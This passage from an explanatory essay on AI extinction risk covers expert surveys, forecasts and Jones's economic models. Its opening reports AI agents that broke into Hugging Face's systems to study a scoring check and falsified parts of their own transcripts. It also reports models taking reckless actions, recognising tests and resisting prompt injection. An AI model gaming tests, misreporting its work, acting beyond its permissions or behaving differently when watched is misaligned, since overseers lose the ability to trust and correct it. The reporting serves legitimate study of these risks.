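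The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published before the investigation, describes the break-in as an attempt to steal answers. METR concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. The agents expected a check on whether they had solved their tasks honestly, so they looked for ways to fool it and to alter the records of their own work. They had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put that check in place, and the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

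METR's findings support the argument about instrumental goals. The agents were only trying to get a passing score, but in doing so they gathered information and allies, hid what they were doing and broke into another company's computers. The findings also undermine Thorstad's claim that an AI which understands its instructions won't make dangerous mistakes. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they joined in anyway.

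But the agents' aims were familiar. Carlsmith had observed in 2025 that AI systems mostly misbehave to finish a task or serve some other goal that people can easily recognise. METR found nothing like a plan to harm humanity, and wanting to pass a test gives an agent no obvious reason to make one. These numbers also can't be used to estimate how often agents would behave this way, because most of those that tried to cheat had tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

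METR's investigation also had limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse them. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It is easier to support the claim that it was a major warning shot than the claim that it might be the last. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

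Some attacks may result more from a mistaken belief than from a harmful goal. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its model Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. Similarly, a person who fires a gun on a film set, believing it holds blanks, hasn't shown a wish to kill. But the harm can be just as real, and an AI that does dangerous things whenever it thinks its situation isn't real needs to be very good at telling when it is.

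### Good behaviour in tests

Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5 are more encouraging. Anthropic reports that it behaved better than other developers' models and every earlier Claude model except Opus 4.8, which it roughly matched, and Mythos Preview, which did slightly better. It also had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, which tries to hijack a model by placing instructions in text it reads. But it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve users' goals, and its internal activity indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules.

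The prompt-injection result suggests that engineers can reduce a particular weakness once they know how to test for it. Such results are weaker evidence about the model's motives, because Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was aware of being tested and reasoned about grades at significant rates, sometimes without saying so. That makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model considered that it might be in a test in 900 of a hypothetical 1,000 test runs, only the other 100 would show how it behaves when it hasn't considered this.

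It is hard to tell from good test results whether an AI has good motives, because an AI with bad motives would also have a reason to behave well in a test. An AI with good motives might still be good at recognising tests. It might also consider that it is being tested without believing it, and an AI that does suspect a test may behave no differently from one that doesn't.

Tests of present systems are also limited as evidence about extinction because no present AI has near-absolute power within reach. On Tarsney's analysis, that is when the temptation to seize power is greatest. Good behaviour today therefore can't show whether a superintelligence would seize power, and neither can the July attack, because breaking into a company to pass a test is very different from killing people who could no longer resist.

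### When people supply the motive

An AI without goals of its own can still be dangerous if someone tells it to kill. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists misuse by small groups, particularly with biological and cyber weapons, separately from the danger of AI systems developing goals their makers didn't intend. Thorstad's objections don't apply to misuse, because the person giving the orders supplies the motive.

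Very few people want everyone dead, but if one person in ten million did, there would be 800 of them. Most of them lack the skill to carry it out, and an AI could supply that skill. A weapon designed with an AI's help would still probably leave survivors. An autonomous superintelligence ordered to cause extinction would be more dangerous, because it could keep looking for survivors after the person who gave the order had died. Making AI systems more obedient would increase this danger. To reduce it, they would have to refuse some orders and stop people from removing that refusal, while still allowing their makers to correct them.

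Amodei also fears that a government could use AI to create a worldwide totalitarian state. Such a state might be an existential catastrophe, but its rulers would have little reason to cause extinction, because they would want to live and would probably want people to rule over.

War between states could kill enormous numbers of people even if every AI did what its owners wanted. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's superintelligence will destroy its country. It may prefer to attack now, even if war carries a 20% chance of the same result. This could happen even if neither government wants a war. Both might be safer if neither built superintelligence.

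A war would cause extinction only if it killed everyone on both sides and in neutral countries, which no government would be likely to intend. Nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. An engineered disease that spread out of control might come closer, and so might automated weapons that kept fighting after the people who could stop them were dead. War also gives governments a reason to build factories that can run without people, since an enemy would try to kill the workers. An AI would need such factories to survive without humanity.

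## How likely do informed people think it is?

Informed people's estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Researchers often call such an estimate a person's "p(doom)". Some use it to mean the chance of extinction and others include permanent disempowerment, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect different futures. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret without its exact wording and time span.

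### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts ran it in October 2023, inviting people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Of the 18,459 people whose email addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitation offered $50 and described the survey only vaguely, so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views about AI risk.

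Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues also asked most of them one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, to see how much the wording mattered.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
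| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14.5%. A journalist can make the same survey sound moderate by reporting the median or alarming by reporting the mean.

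The answers about losing control are a reason to distrust the rest. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave higher answers, as also happened in the 2022 survey. Naming a particular cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

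None of the questions was about extinction alone. A respondent who answered 5% might have put extinction at 1% and permanent disempowerment at 4%.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get better answers through debate. It ran from June to October 2022 and, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. They argued in teams and competed for prizes. The organisers hoped the experts and superforecasters would come to agree, but the two groups still disagreed at the end, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts.

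The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. For nuclear war, the figures were 0.074% and 0.55%. The experts' estimates were seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters', but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a possible cause of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the reverse of their ranking for extinction. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing such a disaster by 2100, and AI about 2%. The experts still ranked AI first, at 12%, with nuclear war at 8%. The superforecasters' answers fit the evidence that a nuclear war could kill billions of people but would probably leave survivors.

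Toby Ord had estimated a much wider gap between AI and other risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

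Later papers often present these figures as chances of extinction, including *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The difference matters most for AI, because AI could permanently subjugate humanity without killing everyone. That may partly explain why Ord considered AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the tournament's forecasters put it at five times.

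### How well they predicted AI progress

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but the tournament also included questions about near-term AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians. AI did so in July 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, for the advances that did happen, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% and experts had given 24.6%.

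Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. But an average that covers only advances that happened favours bold forecasters, because it leaves out any advances they wrongly expected.

The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey underestimated progress too. They thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

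These mistakes cast some doubt on the low extinction figures. People who expected advanced AI to arrive late in the century allowed little time for it to cause extinction before 2100, so they should raise their estimates if it comes sooner. But some forecasters gave low figures because they thought the last survivors would be very hard to kill, and those forecasters have less reason to change their estimates.

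### What changed by 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute is surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that ended on 10 June 2026, in which the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is a threshold for global catastrophe, not extinction.

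The panel gave separate answers for two futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert gave these figures:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if it progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to new rules before a global catastrophe happened.

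Experts in the 2022 tournament had given the same kind of catastrophe a 12% chance of happening by 2100. Over the next four years AI progressed faster than they expected, but the typical expert's estimate didn't clearly rise, although the two panels had different members.

The two futures also give a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' mistake about AI progress matters. A catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the same were true of extinction, a superforecaster who had assumed slow progress would have to raise their estimate from 0.38% to about 2%, much closer to the experts' 3%. Most superforecasters probably didn't assume progress would be that slow, so the correction should be smaller.

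Public forecasters give a similar figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the average user of Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

Opinion about policy may have changed more than opinion about the probability of extinction. In 2023, 35% of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced AI. The surveys had different questions and respondents, which may explain part of the difference.

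National-security professionals are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of those it surveyed thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above the highest they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The survey closed before the agents' attacks of summer 2026.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

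On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) quotes his statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon was describing other people's beliefs, and he gave no probability. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the belief only to "some" of the people working on AI.

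Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, gave no figure but wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that senior employees are the most concerned.

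Hubinger's estimate is a much stronger claim than the 10% that AI researchers gave in 2022 when AI Impacts asked about losing control, though Nolan calls the two close. The researchers' question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. If the chance of extinction were the same every year, 10% in a decade would mean about 1% a year and 65% in a century, while the tournament experts' 3% by 2100 would mean about 0.04% a year. The chance needn't be the same every year, because much of the danger may come when superintelligence is first used.

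Other researchers have made claims that are easy to confuse with Hubinger's. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The article gives no time span for his estimate. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. People might survive such a loss of control, so the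 risk of extinction could be lower.

Geoffrey Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He doesn't say when this would happen, but he thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

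Irving says his 50% figure isn't meant to be precise and reflects unresolved basic disagreements about AI. Those disagreements wouldn't justify 50% by themselves, since people can disagree about whether something is a one-in-a-thousand danger. Irving also bases his estimate on what AI systems may be able to do, what may motivate them and how people may respond.

These researchers are far more worried than the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. That expert gave only a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress, and most such catastrophes would leave survivors. The panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face in July, which may have changed some members' views.

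### Who gives the answers

Sceptics may be less willing than worried people to answer a survey about AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Grace and colleagues checked the survey for this kind of bias and found no sign of a large effect, but they couldn't question most of the people who hadn't responded.

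Of the researchers who answered the question about long-run effects, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The response rate was 15%, so if everyone who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, the share among all those invited would be only about 6%. Those who replied and those who didn't are unlikely to differ that much, but the survey can't rule out a smaller difference.

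People who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk can give very different answers from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, its audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The researchers' average was 16.2%. The Harvard question differed slightly and was asked more than two years later, but the audience was also self-selected.

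The employees who spoke out in September were also self-selected. Some people join Anthropic because they already fear advanced AI, and employees who see little danger had less reason to reply to Coxon. But the most worried people may refuse to work for an AI company, and those who do may lose money if the company slows down.

Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain runaway self-improvement was only months away.

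Experts in AI may not be experts in its risks. Field finds that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues note that people who have thought more about AI risk tend to give higher estimates. This may be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

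In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text people wrote, including earlier surveys and warnings, so their answers partly repeat what people had already said and aren't an independent opinion.

### A millionfold difference from wording

Grace and colleagues describe an even larger wording effect in a related study. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million. People gave far lower figures when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

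Most people have little practice with very small probabilities. Someone who wants to express "unlikely, but worth worrying about" may write 5% without examples, but a far smaller figure after reading the odds of being struck by lightning. Such examples may correct an exaggeration or push people towards figures that are too low. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

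Even careful organisations can misreport what people answered. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members to predict what the panel would later conclude, rather than what they thought would happen. A writer called titotal explained why the first report of the answers was misleading, and the institute corrected it.

### Are the figures any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can count similar past events, as an insurer does with house fires, or apply a well-tested theory, as astronomers do to the path of an asteroid. Neither method works for extinction from AI, so only personal judgement is left. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should restrict people's freedom based on judgements that reasonable people can reject.

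The probability is hard to estimate by counting past events because people disagree about which ones are similar. None of the thousands of technologies invented so far has caused human extinction, which suggests that the chance is tiny. But every other human species that shared the Earth with ours has died out, which suggests that living alongside a more capable rival is dangerous. Most disputes about the probability are about which comparison is better. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps among Field's experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

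Experience won't quickly show which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%. The first is giving survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so if everyone is still alive after ten years, that would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that there is no objective probability, but argues that experts' judgements can still help governments set priorities. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is implicitly judging the risk acceptable, even if it refuses to name a figure.

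Grace and colleagues add that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when some guesses are too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by the wording of the question.

Forecasters can also test their accuracy on smaller events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public said 35%. Poor forecasts of such events would be a reason to doubt forecasts of extinction, though accurate ones wouldn't prove that anyone can predict it.

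Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no law should depend on the difference between 3% and 5%. But if the estimates are unreliable, so are confident claims that the risk is almost zero. Comparisons between dangers may be more reliable than the figures. The tournament's two groups disagreed greatly about the size of the risks but agreed that AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Governments may be able to choose sensible policies without agreeing on a probability.

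### How much "non-negligible" covers

Premise 3 of the case for caution is that the chance of extinction is non-negligible. Multiplying that chance by the eight billion people now alive gives the expected number of deaths. The actual number would be either zero or eight billion, so the expected number is a way to compare risks, not a forecast. For comparison, about 60 million people die each year from all causes.

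| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Equivalent in ordinary deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | About seven weeks |
| 1% | 80 million | About 16 months |
| 10% | 800 million | About 13 years |

In a world of about eight billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million expected deaths, and Irving's 50% means four billion. The two answers that differed by a factor of a million, 5% and 1 in 20 million, mean 400 million and 400 expected deaths respectively.

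Even a 0.1% chance would justify large precautions if they cost little, but perhaps not a delay that cost tens of millions of lives.

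## How much extinction risk would economic growth be worth?

Developing AI more slowly would mean forgoing income as well as losing lives. American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and some economists think that AI able to do its own research could raise that rate to 10% or more. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for such growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) called this the "Oppenheimer question", after the physicist who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

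### When to switch it off

In Jones's first model, people can use a powerful AI for as many years as they like and then switch it off for good. They choose the number of years, T, in advance. The other symbols are:

- g, the yearly growth in consumption while the AI is running
- δ, the chance in each year of use that the AI kills everyone
- c, what the average person consumes in a year, which starts at c₀ and reaches c₀e^(gT)
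- u(c), the utility of a year of life at that level of consumption, on a scale where being dead is zero

The chance of surviving T years of use is e^(−δT). Jones keeps the model simple by supposing that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the number of people and ρ is the rate at which a planner discounts the future. N and ρ multiply everything, so they have no effect on the best choice of T. To find that choice, set the derivative with respect to T to zero. This gives

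δ × u(c) = g × u′(c) × c

where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. The left side is the loss from running the AI slightly longer, and the right side is the gain. Dividing both sides by δ × u′(c) × c gives the rule for the best stopping point, c*:

v(c*) = u(c*) / (u′(c*) × c*) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000, so v is about 6.

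Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. Another year of AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six times their consumption, which is equivalent to losing 6% of their consumption. The gain is larger, so they should keep using the AI. If δ is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should never switch the AI on.

### Forty years or four and a half

People who carry on get richer, and the value of a year of life rises until it reaches g/δ. How soon that happens depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion. A higher γ means that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula:

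u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

He sets today's consumption to 1 and picks the constant ū so that v is 6 today. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), v equals 6 + log c and reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher.

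| Risk aversion, γ | Years of use if δ = 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction | If δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% | Never start |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | Never start |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | Never start |

According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones was surprised that people with logarithmic utility would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. In the model, they should use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but for only 20 years if it is 1.25% and two and a half years if it is 1.6%. Above 1.67%, they should not use it at all. No one can estimate the yearly risk precisely enough to distinguish between these cases.

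Risk aversion is a little easier to estimate, because economists can study how people insure themselves and invest. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured coefficient of risk aversion at around 1.5. With that coefficient and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, Jones's rule gives eight years of AI use and an 8% chance of extinction, which is much closer to the cautious answers than to the 40-year gamble.

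### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so a year of life at today's average American consumption has a utility of 6. That would rise to 6.98 if people became 55 times richer, and to 7 with infinite wealth.

On this scale, an average American life today is worth 6 and a life of infinite wealth only 7. Someone choosing between today's standard of living forever and a gamble on infinite wealth should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth 6. That limit is too high, since ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide part of the gain without the gamble. When Jones accounts for this growth in a second model, the acceptable risk falls to 7%.

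Under logarithmic utility, well-being rises without limit as wealth grows, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is hard to imagine anyone accepting such a gamble. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner may refuse AI that can do all human work if nobody can eliminate the risk, and that only unbounded utility reverses this result.

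Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The A.I. Dilemma*, cites an objection to the ceiling by the economist Philip Trammell, that money buys better things as people invent them. The richest person alive a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk in the simple gamble would rise from one in seven to one in four. Cautious answers therefore depend on the view that a very rich future would mostly offer more of what comfortable people already have.

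### Longer lives

Medicine is the most obvious exception to that view. In his second model, Jones lets AI reduce the death rate as well as speed up growth. He also replaces the yearly danger with a transition risk, a one-off chance of disaster when people first put the AI into use. If they survive, they keep it permanently. With today's population and consumption both set to 1, total welfare is

U(g, m) = ū/r − 1/((γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)), where r = ρ − b + m

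Here b is the birth rate and m is the yearly chance that a person dies. The rate r measures how quickly the future loses weight in the total: discounting and deaths raise it, and births lower it. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and today's mortality at 1%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years, so r starts at 2%. If δ now stands for the one-off risk, adopting AI is worthwhile as long as (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. For γ = 2, the results are:

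| Future | Welfare | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: 2% growth, 1% mortality | 325 | |
| AI brings 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite wealth at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality | 458 | 29% |
| AI brings infinite wealth and halves mortality | 467 | 30% |

The formula shows why medical advances matter so much more than faster growth. Without AI, the first term is 350 and the second subtracts 25. Faster growth can only shrink the second term, so it can add 25 at most. Halving mortality raises the first term to 467, because people live longer and each extra year is worth almost as much as the one before. For each person, only the total chance of dying matters, whether from AI or from a disease such as cancer.

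A higher coefficient of risk aversion (γ) hardly changes this. With γ = 3, the acceptable risk is 1.9% for 10% growth alone and 26.5% if AI also halves mortality. With nearly logarithmic utility, the two figures are 35% and 57%.

These results are the best economic argument for speed, but they depend on the danger ending once people have adopted AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers an AI that behaves well at first and causes extinction later, perhaps because its goals don't suit new circumstances and it resists correction. In Jones's formula, a lasting extinction risk of 0.5% a year would count the same as ordinary deaths, so it would cancel the whole benefit of cutting mortality from 1% to 0.5%.

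The second model also allows only two choices, adopting AI now or never, and it assumes that mortality would never improve without AI. Someone who rejects a 29% risk in this model therefore gives up forever the longer lives that AI would bring. In reality, people might get the same medical advances some years later and more safely.

### Now, later or never

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Extending his second model shows how much difference waiting makes. Suppose that γ = 2, that AI would bring 10% growth and halve mortality, and that the transition risk today is 10%. If the choice is now or never, people should adopt the AI, because 10% is well below the 29% cutoff. But if they can wait, with ordinary growth and mortality in the meantime, a one-year wait is better if it lowers the risk to about 9.5%, and a ten-year wait is better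 if it lowers the risk to about 5%.

So a risk can be acceptable in Jones's sense and still be a good reason to slow down. The 29% is the highest risk people should accept when they have no safer option, and it is little help in deciding whether they should look for one.

Houlden made two similar changes to the first model. He allowed the economy to grow by 2% a year when AI is off, and he spread the danger over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, these changes reduced the best period of use from 37 years to 15. Because the economy would grow without AI, only the extra growth counts as a benefit of using it, and extinction would destroy a richer future. With γ = 2 and ordinary discount rates, the two changes make it best not to use the AI at all.

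He then considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause improved welfare only when risk aversion was low and either the future was lightly discounted or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%, and in other cases it reduced that value by up to about 0.4%. A more risk-averse planner gains less from the pause because Jones's rule already limits how long that planner runs the AI. With γ = 2, the planner would switch it off after about five years, so the lower yearly risk would reduce the total risk by at most half a percentage point.

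Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by a fixed proportion for every year of waiting. If it falls by 10% a year, a five-year pause would lower the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would lower it to 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code stopped at the best answer nearby, so it could miss a better one further away. The corrected results favour a pause in some cases where the original results did not. Houlden warns against taking any of the figures too literally.

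The answer depends on how much safety people gain from the extra time, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds a scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgements in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the original path, the chance falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research were much less productive than the scenario requires, keeping the risk similarly low could take years of delay.

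### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He compares the risk with COVID-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones doesn't claim the response to COVID-19 was ideal, so the comparison is only a starting point.

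His main argument is that if an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP annually, if the money removed the whole risk.

Jones then models less effective spending. In his main case, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction over ten years, and no amount of money could remove more than half of that risk. Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present population, the best level would be 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life,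 the best level averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the simulations, generally because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

The larger figures are inconsistent with his own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The model appears to count one year of lower consumption instead of ten. If so, even the first dollars wouldn't be worth spending in the main case, though they would be if the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%.

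A smaller programme is much easier to defend. In a 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion on safety, about a third of 1% of American GDP. That is roughly $300 for each American, so it would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of extinction by only 3 in 100,000, even counting only American lives. Researchers might not be able to spend $100 billion well in a year, however. In his published chapter, Jones argues that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of his scenarios. By the same simple calculation, ten years of spending 1% would have to reduce the risk by nearly a tenth of a percentage point to be worth the money.

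### Who gets to choose

Jones's models have a single planner who shares everyone's interests, but people with different incomes should accept different levels of risk. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it is best to stop the AI once a person's consumption reaches about $63,000 a year. Someone who already consumes $80,000 should want it switched off today, and should accept it only if the yearly risk were below 0.8%. Someone who consumes $20,000 should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, because a poorer person gains more from each extra dollar and, in money terms, has less to lose by dying.

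The formula fails for the very poor. With γ = 2, it gives a year of life on less than about $5,700 a negative value, which would mean that many people alive today would be better off dead. Jones chose his numbers to fit the average American, so they would need to be changed before the formula could be used for the whole world. His point that poorer countries may be willing to take larger risks is still plausible, but a decision that could kill everyone would also endanger the people with the most to lose.

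Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI and make these decisions could be more willing to gamble than the average person. Most of the harm from a disaster would also fall on people outside their companies.

Competition can push companies to race even if they all dislike the gamble. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of doom. One firm's restraint doesn't stop the others, so once there are enough firms, all of them race, even though they expect the result to be worse than if nobody had built the technology. In such a market, nobody would follow Jones's rule even if everyone agreed with it. Jones has raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would charge companies for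 part of the risk they impose on others.

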